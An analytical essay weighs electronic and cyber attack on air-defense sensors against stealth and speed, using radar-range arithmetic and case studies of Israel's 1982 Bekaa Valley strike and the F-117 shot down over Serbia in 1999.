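# Cyber and electronic attack on enemy sensors versus faster and stealthier weapons

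## The argument, and how sensors can be attacked

Electronic attack uses radio or other electromagnetic energy to block or deceive an enemy's sensors and communications. Network attack, or cyber attack, means breaking into or disrupting an enemy's computers and data links, the radio connections that pass target information between vehicles and weapons. Militaries use both to get aircraft and missiles past defenses that would otherwise find them and shoot them down. The better-known way to do that is to make the platform (the aircraft, ship, missile or drone that carries the sensors and weapons) faster, more agile or stealthier. Some strategists think a military now gains more by blinding and misleading its enemy than by adding speed or stealth to its platforms.

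Electronic warfare is about as old as military radio. Clark (2021), in *Regaining EMS Superiority Through New Technologies*, testimony to the US Congress on the electromagnetic spectrum (EMS), traces it through three phases. In the First World War, armies located enemy radios and listened in on them but seldom jammed them, partly because jamming drowned out their own. In the Second World War, German defenders jammed the radio aids that British bombers used to navigate, and the Allies used airborne jammers against German radars. Late in the Cold War, the United States turned to stealth to escape this cycle of jammer and counter-jammer. On this account, stealth is itself part of electronic warfare, and US doctrine classes it as "electromagnetic protection", so the choice between better electronics and better aircraft is less clear-cut than advocates on either side suggest.

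### The argument in steps

1. Speed and stealth are relative. They protect an aircraft because they leave the enemy too little time or too little information to act on. Against an enemy who cannot detect, communicate or act in the first place, they add nothing.
2. To hit an aircraft, the enemy has to complete a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it.
3. Each step needs the one before it, so one failure stops the shot.
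4. Disrupting a receiver, a radio link or a piece of software often costs less than designing a new aircraft, and a disrupted defense lets old aircraft through as well as new ones.
5. Breaking one link can therefore be worth more than building a better vehicle.

Hardly anyone disputes the kill chain. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general and prominent advocate of stealth, relies on it in Breaking Defense's *Will Stealth Survive As Sensors Improve?* After defenders first detect an aircraft, he says, they must track it and pass the track to a missile. The missile must then find and follow the aircraft, and its fuse must sense the aircraft in time to go off. He concludes that a stealthy aircraft can survive detection because stealth makes the later steps harder too. The disagreement is over whether jamming and hacking break the chain more cheaply than stealth does, and whether they keep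 breaking it once the enemy adapts.

### Greenert's trucks

Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then the head of the US Navy, made an early and prominent version of the argument in "Payloads over Platforms: Charting a New Course", published in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in July 2012. He began by arguing that growing computing power would make stealth "increasingly difficult to maintain" (quoted in Breaking Defense). He wanted the Navy to move from "luxury-car" platforms to "trucks", plain hulls or airframes that stay in production for decades while the Navy swaps the weapons, sensors and drones they carry (USNI News, *A New Kind of Carrier Air Wing*, 2012). He also argued that a yard learns to build a hull more cheaply by building it repeatedly (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2012).

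In this plan, Greenert proposed "electronic-warfare payloads to confuse or jam threat sensors" alongside longer-range weapons and unmanned systems. In the same passage, which survives on RallyPoint, a social network for service members, he also cautioned that better sensors "do not herald the end of stealth". Critics nevertheless took the article as an attack on the F-35, the stealth fighter that the Pentagon was then buying, but the Navy denied that it was one. USNI News went further than Greenert and concluded that stealth, speed and maneuverability were all losing value.

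Greenert (2012) went further in *Imminent Domain*, published that December, calling the spectrum and computer networks a domain of war perhaps more important than land, sea, air and space. He described attacking the enemy's "whole kill chain" by keeping the enemy from tracking US forces, blocking the messages that carry targeting information, and decoying the weapons that still arrive. He also warned that dependence on the spectrum could become an Achilles' heel for the United States. The article gives no costs and compares no outcomes. Speaking to reporters, Greenert ranked electronic warfare level with stand-alone stealth, not above it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Future of Airpower from the Fleet*. He came closest to the full argument in a 2015 speech, when he said "You can only go so fast" and that stealth "may be overrated", according to Business Insider's *A top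 US Navy top officer thinks that one of the F-35's most hyped capabilities is 'overrated'*.

Each service's doctrine matched the aircraft it bought. The Air Force had committed to an all-stealth combat fleet and retired its EF-111 radar-jamming aircraft in 1998. The Navy had 79 of a planned 114 EA-18G Growlers, its own jamming aircraft, when Breaking Defense compared the two services. The idea has since spread well beyond one admiral. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, made it a program in *Control Red Perception* (2022) ("Red" is the usual label for the adversary). China's armed forces have a similar approach, which Clark calls "system destruction warfare", that aims countermeasures at particular nodes of the American network.

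### Where an air defense is open to attack

An integrated air defense links radars, command posts, missiles and fighters so that one unit's detection can guide another's shot. In a 2021 paper for the Mitchell Institute, Peter Mattes, a US Air Force officer, divides its work into air surveillance, battle management and weapons control. His version for Air & Space Forces Magazine splits surveillance into five tasks: detect (pick up a radar echo), initiate (turn repeated echoes into a track), identify (decide whose aircraft it is), correlate (match reports of the same aircraft from different radars) and maintain (keep the track up to date).

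| Function | What has to happen | How an attacker can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Air surveillance | Radars find aircraft, and the system builds tracks from their reports | Noise that hides echoes; false echoes; altered or deleted tracks |
| Battle management | Commanders judge the threat and assign a weapon to it | Jammed radio links; disrupted command-post computers |
| Weapons control | A precise radar and the missile's own sensor follow the aircraft to the end | Noise or false signals against the radar, the missile's data link or its seeker |

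Noise jamming, the simplest of these techniques, floods part of the spectrum with energy so that a receiver loses the signal it needs. In *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Bronk (2025) explains why jamming from a distance has become harder. A jamming aircraft that stays out of missile range has to overpower a large ground radar with a compact transmitter. Modern radars also change frequency quickly and filter out most energy that arrives from outside the main beam. Jamming is easier from the aircraft under attack, because the radar has to point its main beam at that aircraft to guide a missile.

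Creating false targets takes less power than noise jamming but more precision. The jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back a slightly altered copy, so the radar shows an aircraft at the wrong distance or in the wrong place. The operators may not notice the deception, whereas they can tell from a screen full of noise that someone is jamming them.

Satellite-navigation spoofing applies the same principle to a different receiver. Signals from navigation satellites are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can send stronger imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position. Spoofing mainly affects weapons and drones that steer by satellite, including guided shells in Ukraine.

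Network attack works through digital code rather than the strength or shape of a signal, but in practice the two methods overlap. Bronk describes an intruder who breaks into an air defense network solely to learn how its software interprets radar signals. An aircraft could later use that knowledge to transmit a signal that might make the defenders' screens drop real contacts or show false ones. The result would look like a cyber attack, though the aircraft had delivered it by radio.

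These attacks differ from destroying a radar with a missile. Air forces have long used anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own transmissions, but US doctrine blurs the distinction by counting them as electromagnetic attack, as Clark's definitions show. Keeping air defenses from working is usually called suppression, and it covers jamming, deception, destruction and the threat of attack. A radar may fall silent because a missile hit it, because an intruder crashed its computer, or because its crew switched it off for fear of a missile. These cases look alike from a distance, but only some of them support the argument for electronic and network attack.

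### How far a radar reaches

A radar detects an aircraft when the echo stands out clearly enough from the noise in the receiver. The pulse weakens with the square of the distance as it spreads out toward the aircraft, and the echo weakens by the same rule on its way back. The returning energy therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, which gives the detection range R:

R ∝ (σ / N)^(1/4)

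Here σ is the radar cross-section, or how large the aircraft appears to the radar, and N is the noise power in the receiver. The radar's power, antenna and wavelength determine the constant. Stealth design reduces σ, and jamming raises N. Reducing σ by a given factor shortens the range as much as raising N by the same factor.

Because of the fourth root, large changes in cross-section or noise reduce detection range only modestly. Suppose a radar detects an ordinary aircraft at 300 km. Cutting the cross-section by a factor of 100 reduces the range to about 95 km, since the fourth root of 100 is about 3.16. Raising the noise by a factor of 100 has the same effect. Doing both lowers the ratio of cross-section to noise by a factor of 10,000, whose fourth root is 10, so the range drops to 30 km.

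| Aircraft | Detection range | Flight time to the radar at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no jamming | 300 km | 20 minutes |
| Cross-section 100 times smaller | 95 km | about 6 minutes |
| Noise 100 times higher | 95 km | about 6 minutes |
| Both | 30 km | 2 minutes |

The two effects multiply, so either one alone shrinks the area the radar covers to a tenth, and both together shrink it to a hundredth. This opens gaps between neighboring radars that strike aircraft can fly through. Speed helps the attacker less, because to cut the warning from 20 minutes to 2 at the same detection range, the aircraft would have to fly at 9,000 km/h, more than seven times the speed of sound.

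Rebecca Grant, a defense analyst who had worked for the US Air Force's leadership, used the same relation in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999), the best-known public defense of stealth. She wrote that a tenfold smaller cross-section cuts detection range by 44 percent, as the fourth root predicts. She also used the relation to argue that stealth is hard to counter, because detecting an aircraft with a cross-section a thousand times smaller at the same range takes a thousand times the radar power.

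The formula simplifies how real aircraft and radars behave. An aircraft's cross-section changes with the angle of view and the radar's wavelength, so no single value of σ describes it. Only the noise that remains after the radar has hopped frequencies and filtered affects detection, so a jammer that triples its power may gain little if the radar has already moved to another frequency.

### Burn-through

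The example above holds the noise constant, which roughly fits a jammer that keeps its distance. When the target carries its own jammer, the jamming gets stronger as the aircraft approaches, but the echo strengthens faster. The jamming travels only from aircraft to radar, so its strength varies inversely with the square of the distance, while the radar's signal travels out and back, so the echo varies inversely with the fourth power. Halving the distance therefore makes the jamming 4 times stronger and the echo 16 times stronger. The distance at which the echo becomes strong enough for the radar to detect the aircraft through its jamming is called the burn-through range. As long as the jamming is stronger than the receiver's ordinary noise, this range varies with the square root of the ratio of the aircraft's radar cross-section to the jammer's power.

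Reducing an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens burn-through range more than detection range, because burn-through range varies with the square root of cross-section and detection range with the fourth root. Suppose a radar burns through an ordinary aircraft's jamming at 50 km. An aircraft with a hundredth of the cross-section and the same jammer could get to 5 km before burn-through, or it could keep the 50 km range with a hundredth of the jamming power. As Grant puts it, the jammer power an aircraft needs falls in proportion to its radar cross-section.

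### The quarrel over stealth

This arithmetic is relevant to *The Future of Stealth Military Doctrine* (Kostis, 2025), a critique published by National Defense University Press, the US military's academic publisher. Kostis argues that no aircraft can stay hidden as it nears an air defense, because at some burn-through range radar will detect it whatever its cross-section and whatever jamming supports it. He calls electronic warfare "the major factor" in a stealth aircraft's survival, and infers that cheaper, non-stealthy jets with good jammers, such as the French Rafale, cancel the advantage of stealth.

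Kostis is right that a burn-through range always exists, but that range depends on the aircraft's cross-section, and his inference would hold only if it didn't. By the figures above, a non-stealthy jet needs a hundred times the jamming power to get as close as a stealthy one. Kostis doesn't compare jammer power or cost, and he neither names nor gives figures for the "operational tests" he cites to show that stealth aircraft need heavy electronic support. Bronk, who doesn't favor stealth for its own sake, draws the opposite conclusion from the same physics. He judges that even with a very capable jammer, there are limits to how far any aircraft can penetrate Russian or Chinese defenses, and that those limits are tighter for aircraft without a small cross-section.

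His better points are that stealth varies with a radar's wavelength and position. The B-2 bomber reflects very little energy back to the short-wavelength radars that guide missiles but a considerable amount to radars with wavelengths of a meter or more. Stealth aircraft also reflect more from the side than from the front, so radars spread across a region are more likely to detect them. Long-wavelength radars are imprecise, so they can warn that an aircraft is present but struggle to guide a missile to it. However, Norman Friedman, a naval analyst and longtime skeptic of stealth, told Breaking Defense that many radars working together can combine brief detections into a usable track.

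Grant's evidence is more concrete but also has gaps. She reported computer simulations of an attack on a capital city ringed with overlapping missile batteries. At low altitude, defenders could take valid shots at an ordinary aircraft for 23 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for an aircraft with a reduced radar cross-section on all sides. At high altitude the figures were 29 and 8. An aircraft with stealth only at the front fared little better than the ordinary one, because it exposed its untreated sides and tail over the target and on the way out. The model counted chances to shoot, not aircraft lost, and Grant simplified it to keep the results unclassified. The most important gap here is that the published results compare only aircraft shapes, not the benefit of a dollar spent on stealth with that of a dollar spent on jamming.

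She adds the combat record of the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, which flew 1,297 sorties against Iraq in 1991 without a loss. Jamming aircraft in the area did not help it on the first night, according to analysts she cites, but its crews welcomed such help on later missions. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999. Host (2010), in *The Radar Game II*, reported that Grant held to her case in an updated edition, where she argued for more advanced stealth fighters to counter better ground radars.

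The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Grant wrote that the effects of stealth "multiply" alongside jamming and better munitions. Deptula accepted that future stealth aircraft might need jamming support, though far less than older jets. Kostis would keep stealth but move it onto small, slow, autonomous drones that attack in swarms and rely on confusion more than speed. A case in which stealthy aircraft succeed under heavy jamming is therefore poor evidence for either side.

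Unlike stealth, jamming requires transmitting a signal, which defenders can use to locate the jammer and guide missiles to it, as Kostis concedes. Rob McHenry, the deputy director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expects this problem to get worse. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's No. 2 Sees Quantum Sensing as Threat to Stealth*, he predicted that new sensors would find anything that emits a kilowatt of energy. McHenry also thinks the stealth era may be closing, and he expects speed and self-defense, including missiles that shoot down other missiles, to matter more.

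### After detection, and after discovery

Stealth and jamming both reduce the ratio of echo to noise, and both eventually fail as the aircraft nears the radar. A network attack can work even after detection. The radar may receive a strong echo at 300 km and report it correctly, but an intruder may then delete or shift the track in the command post's computer, or stop the message to the missile battery. This doesn't depend on the aircraft's radar cross-section or a jammer's power, so there is no burn-through range. A slow, old, highly visible aircraft would benefit as much as a fast, stealthy one. This is the strongest form of the claim that breaking a link can be worth more than building a better vehicle.

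Network attack usually needs an exploit, a way into a system through a particular flaw, and the exploit stops working once the defender fixes that flaw. A battery that can operate on its own radar while cut off from the network may not be affected at all. Electronic attack has a milder version of the same problem. Carlo Kopp, an Australian analyst, argued on the site Air Power Australia that jamming exploits specific weaknesses that the attacker must learn about beforehand, whereas stealth works against the basic physics of radar.

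Kopp's objection has become stronger as radars have become digital. A jamming signal designed against an analog radar could stay useful for a long time, but Bronk reports that crews can now change the signal patterns of many Russian and Chinese radars through a USB connection. When US F-35s patrolled NATO's eastern border in early 2022, their sensors at times failed to identify a Russian S-300 missile system that intelligence had already located, apparently because its radar was using a wartime mode that NATO had never recorded. The F-35s captured the new signal, which allowed analysts to update their libraries, but in a war the pilots would have first encountered it in combat. An aircraft's stealthy shape cannot become outdated this quickly, though sensors can get better at detecting it over the years.

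### What to ask of a case

Combat supplies most of the evidence for and against the argument, and nobody refights a raid with the jammers switched off to see what difference they made. How much a case can prove depends on the answers to these questions:

- **What was attacked?** A radar receiver, a data link, a navigation signal and a command-post computer are different targets, and a bomb on any of them is a different kind of attack.
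- **What changed?** Confused operators matter if fewer missiles flew, fewer of them hit, or more aircraft came home.
- **What else changed at the same time?** Surprise, better training, longer-ranged missiles or a simultaneous bombing campaign could produce the same result.
- **How long did the effect last?** An hour may suffice for one raid and count for little in a war of years.
- **Who says so?** Attackers gain from a reputation for secret powers, beaten defenders may prefer to blame a mysterious weapon over their own crews, and manufacturers have products to sell.

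## Lebanon, 1982: Israel blinds Syria's air defenses

In October 1973 the Israeli Air Force attacked Syria's surface-to-air missile batteries on the Golan Heights and lost six aircraft while destroying only one battery. In June 1982 it attacked Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, near the Syrian border, and destroyed most of them in an afternoon without losing a plane. Between the raids, Israel had learned to record, trick and jam the radars that guided the missiles. It had also bought better fighters and weapons, so comparing the two raids is useful but doesn't isolate the effect of electronic attack.

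### The failure of 1973

Egypt and Syria opened the Yom Kippur War with a surprise attack on 6 October 1973. The next day Israel launched Operation Model 5, a prepared plan to destroy every Syrian missile battery on the Golan front. The aircraft would fly in very low, beneath the radars, and then drop unguided bombs from medium altitude. But the batteries had moved since Israel last located them, and Israel had little equipment for locating radars by their signals. The attackers found few targets, and their low approach brought them under fire from Syrian anti-aircraft guns.

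Published counts of losses in the raid differ by a factor of four. The lower count is six F-4 Phantoms, with two crewmen killed and nine captured. The higher is 24 aircraft, with nine men killed and 15 captured. The lower count fits the raid itself, because six two-seat Phantoms carry 12 men and it accounts for 11 of them. The higher count averages one man lost per aircraft, so it probably includes single-seat Skyhawks that fell elsewhere that day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) reports that Israel lost 50 aircraft on both fronts in the first three days, over about 1,220 sorties. The higher count would be nearly half of that total.

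David Ivry, the air force's second in command in 1973 and its commander in 1982, blames the lack of time. In *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982*, he writes that before the 1973 war the air force had asked for 48 hours to deal with missile sites and air bases before doing anything else. It never got them because enemy troops were advancing from the first day, and in his view its plans were never tested.

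A small test came later in the war, against Egypt. *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (Milstein, 2016) reports the account of Eliahu Yitzhaki, who led the air force's electronic warfare division in 1982. On 17 October four jets flew in low to attack missile batteries, and the defenders hit all four. The air force planned its next such operation with the electronic warfare staff. This time the aircraft flew high, and none was hit. Yitzhaki had reason to credit his own branch, and Israeli troops had by then crossed the Suez Canal, which may have unsettled the Egyptian batteries. Still, the aircraft and crews are unlikely to have changed much in a few days, so they probably don't explain the difference.

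### Learning the radars

Ivry writes that in January 1974 the air force recorded its lessons in a document that asked for an anti-missile "system" rather than any particular weapon. The system took eight years to build. Amos Amir, then the head of operations, told Milstein that the first problem was finding out where a missile battery was now, not where it had been ten hours ago. The air force built a command post to collect that information, bought small unmanned aircraft to supply it, and acquired weapons that let pilots strike from a distance.

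Syria moved its first missile brigades into the Bekaa in April 1981, after Israel had shot down two Syrian helicopters. It left many of the batteries in place for months, which gave Israel time to practice. Israeli crews rehearsed against dummy sites in the Negev desert. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that drones meanwhile tested the frequencies of the Syrian radars and radios.

The best evidence for this step comes from outside Israel. Six weeks after the battle, analysts at the US National Photographic Interpretation Center, who had no interest in flattering either side, wrote a secret briefing note titled *Probable Syrian Counter-Antiradiation Missile Tactics Syria-Lebanon Border SAM Site S25* (1982). They reported that Israel had collected the characteristics of individual Syrian radars and could "fingerprint" each one, which made its radar-homing missiles more effective.

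### The afternoon of 9 June

Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982 to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization. On the night of 7 June, Syria moved more SA-6 mobile missile batteries from the Golan into the Bekaa. Israeli drones spotted five of them, bringing the number of targets to 19, which gave the attack its name, Operation Mole Cricket 19. Ivry had already recommended waiting a day because he expected the Syrian layout to change.

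The attack began at 14:00 on 9 June. Syria immediately ordered its patrolling fighters to land, and within five minutes none were in the air, according to Ivry. The missile crews could then fire at any aircraft without checking whose it was.

Israel first sent in drones that appeared on Syrian screens as attacking aircraft, and the Syrian crews switched on their radars to engage them. A radar-guided battery cannot aim unless its radar is transmitting, but those transmissions let anyone listening learn its position and frequency. Each crew that responded to the drones therefore confirmed a target for the Israeli aircraft following them.

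Israel then jammed the Syrian defenses. Ivry doubled the number and power of the jammers and had his aircraft drop twice as much chaff (clouds of metallic strips that return false echoes) as the air force's own analysts had calculated they needed. He describes the result as "almost total blindness" among the defenders. Syria reportedly launched 57 SA-6 missiles to no effect, which fits his description, though crews may have fired some of them at drones. Israel could not listen to a channel while jamming it, and Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that much of the skill lay in knowing when not to jam.

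Accounts disagree about what destroyed the batteries. The magazine credits Phantoms firing anti-radiation missiles. Milstein describes a Phantom squadron whose crews released one-ton guided bombs and steered them onto the target through a camera in the nose. Its commander, Avi Barber, identified an SA-6 battery from 32 km away and bombed it from slightly closer. The plan allotted four $1 million bombs to each battery, or $76 million for all 19. Time's report on the fighting, *Into the Wild Blue Electronically*, mentioned both radar-homing missiles and guided weapons, and Israel most likely used both. An anti-radiation missile needs a transmitting radar, whereas a camera-guided bomb needs only a known location. If bombs destroyed many of the batteries, the electronic operations mainly served to find the batteries and protect the bombers.

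After about 20 minutes, Syria sent its fighters back up to disrupt the attack, in small groups a few minutes apart and along the same route. Israel jammed the radio link between the Syrian pilots and their ground controllers, and Ivry sent in his own fighters four at a time so that they would not shoot each other. By Ivry's count, the Israeli fighters shot down 26 Syrian aircraft in 40 minutes.

Many accounts credit the E-2C Hawkeye, a propeller aircraft with a large radar on its back, with directing those fighters. *Eighty to nil* (Stephens, 2018) treats the battle as the prototype of networked air war, in which pilots get the information they need when they need it. The Hawkeye did send its radar picture to the command post. But Ivry writes that Israel publicized the aircraft's success "as a cover story" for other activity in the air, which he doesn't specify, and that some countries came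 to believe the Hawkeye was the main reason for the victory. Foreign air forces may therefore have spent decades studying an explanation that Israel had planted. Ivry says the aircraft was built for use over the sea and struggled over land, and that Israel later tried to sell it.

### One afternoon or several days

Israel and Syria immediately announced conflicting results. Ariel Sharon, the Israeli defense minister, said Israel had shot down at least 20 Syrian jets and lost none of its own, while Syria claimed to have shot down 35 Israeli planes, according to JTA's *Israel Attacks Syrian Missile Batteries in Beka Valley*. The Soviet military newspaper *Red Star* later raised the Syrian figure to 67. No evidence supports the Arab and Soviet figures, and Matthew Hurley, who reviewed the battle for the US Air Force's *Airpower Journal* in 1989, notes that the Syrians admitted defeat in private.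 The Israeli and Western figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The table includes one of these figures from a separate chapter of *Airpower in 20th Century*, the volume that contains Ivry's account.

| What the count covers | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries, afternoon of 9 June | 13 confirmed destroyed, 6 more silenced | Ivry |
| Batteries, first 110 minutes | 15 of 19 | Milstein |
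| Batteries, 9 June | 17 of 19, the last two on 10 June | Hurley |
| Batteries, first two hours | All 19 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Syrian aircraft, 40 minutes on 9 June | 26 | Ivry |
| Syrian aircraft, 9 June | 29 | Hurley |
| Syrian aircraft, to the cease-fire at noon on 11 June | 82 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Syrian aircraft, three days of air combat | About 90, plus 9 to ground fire | *Airpower in 20th Century* |
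| Syrian aircraft, three days | 97 | Milstein |

The claims about how many batteries Israel destroyed are consistent if "destroyed" sometimes includes batteries that had only stopped transmitting. Another common figure, 29 of 30 batteries, can't describe the first afternoon, when Israel had 19 targets. Syria moved four more batteries into the valley that night, and Israel destroyed them the next day. Ivry believed that his aircraft hit another three about two weeks later. That makes 26, so the figure of 29 makes sense only as a total over a longer period or a wider area.

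The usual claim of 82 to 86 Syrian aircraft shot down covers about two days of fighting, not just the first afternoon. Milstein's figure of 97 is close to the combined losses from air combat and ground fire. None of the Western or Israeli accounts reports an Israeli fighter lost in air combat, but Hurley counts a few helicopters, a reconnaissance Phantom and a Skyhawk lost by the end of July. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the absence of air combat losses was "mainly luck", given how crowded the sky was.

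### What the comparison with 1973 can bear

The day contained two battles, and they support the argument to different degrees.

Most of the nearly 100 aircraft that Ivry set aside to attack the batteries were Phantoms, a type that had failed against Syrian missiles in 1973. In Greenert's terms, the Phantom was a truck with new payloads. A faster or stealthier aircraft can't explain the better result in 1982, so this half of the battle supports the view that sensors matter more than airframes.

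The battle is weaker evidence for jamming in particular, because Israel had also gained guided weapons, live video of its targets and years of rehearsal. The SA-6 could reach only about 24 km, so a crew that released its bomb from about 32 km might have survived that missile without jamming, although the older SA-2 had a longer range. Israel also chose when to attack in 1982, whereas in 1973 it had been fighting off an invasion. Jamming blinded the defenders only while it continued, and it had a lasting effect because bombs and missiles arrived during that time.

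Syria's own mistakes helped Israel. Leonard Perroots, who headed US military intelligence in the 1980s, said that the Syrians had put their radars in the valley instead of on the hills because they "didn't want to dig latrines" (quoted by Hurley). The Syrians also tried to hide sites with smoke, which made them easier to see from the air. Soviet manuals of the time called for frequent moves, dummy sites and camouflage. Crews that followed this guidance would have been harder to find, as Syria's own batteries had shown in 1973.

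The air battle is weaker evidence for electronic attack because Israel also had new fighters. It had received its first F-15s in 1976 and its first F-16s in 1980. They carried radars that could pick out aircraft below them and missiles that could hit a target head-on or from beyond visual range. Most Syrian pilots flew the MiG-21, which was close to obsolete. Israel had also been winning such fights before it used jamming over the Bekaa. According to Trench Art, its F-15s shot down several MiG-21s from 1979 and, on two occasions in 1981, MiG-25s, despite the MiG-25's ability to fly at three times the speed of sound.

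Jamming the radios did hurt the Syrians, and more than it would have hurt other pilots, because Syrian pilots relied on controllers on the ground to tell them where to go. Once they could no longer hear the controllers, they flew on without knowing where the enemy was. But Ivry gives other reasons why they didn't know. They flew too low for radars in Syria to follow them, and Israel had already destroyed the radars in Lebanon.

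Hurley gives great weight to training and tactics. He quotes an unnamed senior Israeli officer who said the Syrians would have lost even in the world's best fighter if they had flown it the same way. The CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) similarly attributes Israel's edge to leadership, training, initiative and more effective use of its weapons. It adds that some of the tactics wouldn't suit open war on the Golan. Hurley's first lesson is that an air force must now win the electronic contest before it can win control of the air, but he warns against drawing too many lessons from such a lopsided battle.

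### What Syria and the Soviet Union changed

Moscow sent the first deputy commander of its air defense forces to find out what had gone wrong. RAND's *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War* (Lambeth 1984) assessed a 1983 article about the air battles in the Soviet air force's monthly magazine. Ivry says a Czech general who had been studying in Moscow in 1982 later told him that the defeat had shocked the Soviet defense establishment and helped bring about glasnost, the political opening of the late 1980s. Ivry says he can't judge the claim about glasnost.

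Syria blamed its Soviet weapons rather than its own handling of them, according to the CIA memorandum. The Soviet Union replaced its lost aircraft and sent new radars, long-range SA-5 missiles with Soviet crews, and an automated command system to link the air defenses. The memorandum attributes much of this aid to Moscow's need to repair relations with Damascus. Syrian tactics changed little. Two years after the battle, the memorandum criticized Syria for still giving priority to advanced airframes and not adjusting how it used them.

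Syria adapted faster at one site near the Lebanese border, where by 23 July 1982, six weeks after the attack, it had placed two SA-6 guidance radars 95 meters apart. If both transmit, a radar-homing missile may steer for the point between them and hit neither. American monitors had picked up no signals from the site, so the National Photographic Interpretation Center inferred that Syria was also keeping Israel from collecting new signals that would identify the radars. The analysts had not seen paired radars anywhere else. Radar silence was easy to copy, and Serbian crews relied on it much more in 1999.

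Some former Israeli air force commanders had foreseen such countermeasures. Ivry recalls that one criticism at a briefing on the evening of the attack was that Israel had exposed its methods in a limited war and might not have them in a bigger one. He had worried about this beforehand. He defends the choice by arguing that the victory deterred Syria from a major war for decades, a claim that can't be tested. Syria's defense minister reportedly concluded that electronic warfare and airpower had decided the battle and that the next war would be fought with missiles aimed at ground targets. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Syria and Iraq began buying Scuds at that point.

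## Serbia, 1999: a stealth aircraft is shot down

On 27 March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 near Belgrade, the first stealth aircraft lost in combat. This happened on the fourth night of Operation Allied Force, NATO's 78-day bombing campaign to make Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, withdraw its forces from Kosovo. The crew used an SA-3, a Soviet missile about two decades older than the aircraft it hit. Serbian crews mostly kept their radars off, unlike the Syrian crews whom Israel had tricked into switching theirs on in Lebanon in 1982. This saved most of the Serbians' mobile batteries but limited them to shooting down two NATO aircraft during the war.

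### The participants' accounts

Mihajlovic (2024) gives the most detailed Serbian account in *Shooting down the stealth fighter*. He has written two books with Djordje Anicic, the battery's deputy commander. He is openly partisan, but he includes times and distances that readers can compare with other accounts.

The battery had a long-wavelength P-18 surveillance radar to search for aircraft and a fire-control radar, with a much shorter wavelength, to track the target and guide the missile. The P-18 had been faulty that evening, and its crew finished repairing it just over an hour before the shot. It then picked up three contacts 23 km away. When one came within about 15 km, the commander, Zoltan Dani, ordered the fire-control radar on. The operators twice failed to hold the target, and each time Anicic had the radar switched off for fear of an anti-radiation missile. On the third search,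 two operators found the aircraft and tracked it by hand from about 13 km. The crew launched two missiles five seconds apart. The second lost its guidance, and the first hit the aircraft at 20:42.

Mihajlovic says the engagement lasted about 23 seconds, but the times he gives add up to more: ten seconds for the first search, five or six for the last, and about 15 for the missile's flight. The 23 seconds may cover only the last search and the missile's flight. The National Interest's *How America's F-117 Stealth Fighter Was Blown Out of the Sky* reports instead that the battery switched on its radar several times, for 20 seconds each time, and that other crew members have since challenged Dani's account.

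The pilot, Dale Zelko, told his side in *The Unthinkable, the Unimaginable Happened*, a lecture at the US Air Force's museum. He said he had bombed a command center in Belgrade and turned northwest when he saw two missiles come up through low cloud. The first passed over him, close enough to rock the aircraft, and the second brought it down. He and the Serbians disagree about which missile hit, but not about how many he saw. He ejected, and a US helicopter team rescued him before dawn.

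Zelko's turn may have made his aircraft easier to detect. Lambeth (2001) reports in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study for the RAND research institute, that engineers at Lockheed Martin, which built the F-117, said afterward that an ordinary banking turn can raise the aircraft's radar cross-section a hundredfold or more. By the fourth-root rule, a hundredfold increase would roughly triple the distance at which a radar could detect it. Zelko had leveled out by the time he saw the missiles, but the Serbian operators had started searching earlier and described a maneuvering target with a large echo.

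### Why an old radar could see it

Stealth shaping reflects radar energy away from the radar that sent it. It works best when the aircraft's surfaces are much larger than the wavelength, so that they behave like tilted mirrors. *Radar versus Stealth* (Westra 2009) explains that designers aim most of these techniques at fire-control radars, whose waves are a few centimeters long. A wavelength of a meter or more is comparable in size to a tail fin or even the whole aircraft. Waves of that length make the structure resonate and scatter energy in many directions, largely regardless of its shape.

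The same long waves make a radar imprecise. The width of its beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A radar with 2-meter waves and a 10-meter antenna has a beam about 0.2 radians across, or 11 degrees, which is 4 km wide at a distance of 20 km. A radar with 3-centimeter waves and a 2-meter antenna has a beam of 0.015 radians, which is 300 meters wide at the same distance. Long-wavelength radars also tend to measure distance less precisely, because they use a narrower band of frequencies.

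A radar like the P-18 could therefore show the crew roughly where to look, but they needed the fire-control radar to aim the missile. The F-117's shape still made it harder for the fire-control radar to detect, which may be one reason the first two searches failed. At 13 km, though, the aircraft was evidently close enough to track.

None of this requires a secret improvement to the P-18 radar. Dani credited "innovation" in his first interview with Western media, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Serbian commander used ‘innovation’ to down stealth fighter*, but Mihajlovic says the radar was unmodified and dismisses the upgrade story as propaganda. Any single recollection deserves some caution, since Dani remembered a moonless night, while Zelko recalled an almost full moon and Mihajlovic describes moonlight on the missiles.

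### What investigators found

The Air Force had not published the conclusions of its inquiry when Lambeth wrote, so his account of it rests on press reports. According to these reports, the investigators blamed a lucky combination of simple tactics, quick learning and improvisation. They reportedly ruled out a stuck bomb-bay door, anti-aircraft guns and a descent below 15,000 feet, and found that the SA-3 had not been working in its normal radar-guided mode. This last finding conflicts with the Serbian account unless it refers to the manual tracking.

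Predictable routes are among the better-supported explanations for the shootdown. NATO's supreme commander had banned flights over Bosnia to protect the peace agreement there, so the F-117s flying from Aviano in Italy followed much the same route in for four nights. Serbian crews could point their long-wavelength radars toward that route. Lambeth also assumes that observers in Italy reported the takeoffs and that scattered radars relayed brief detections of the aircraft.

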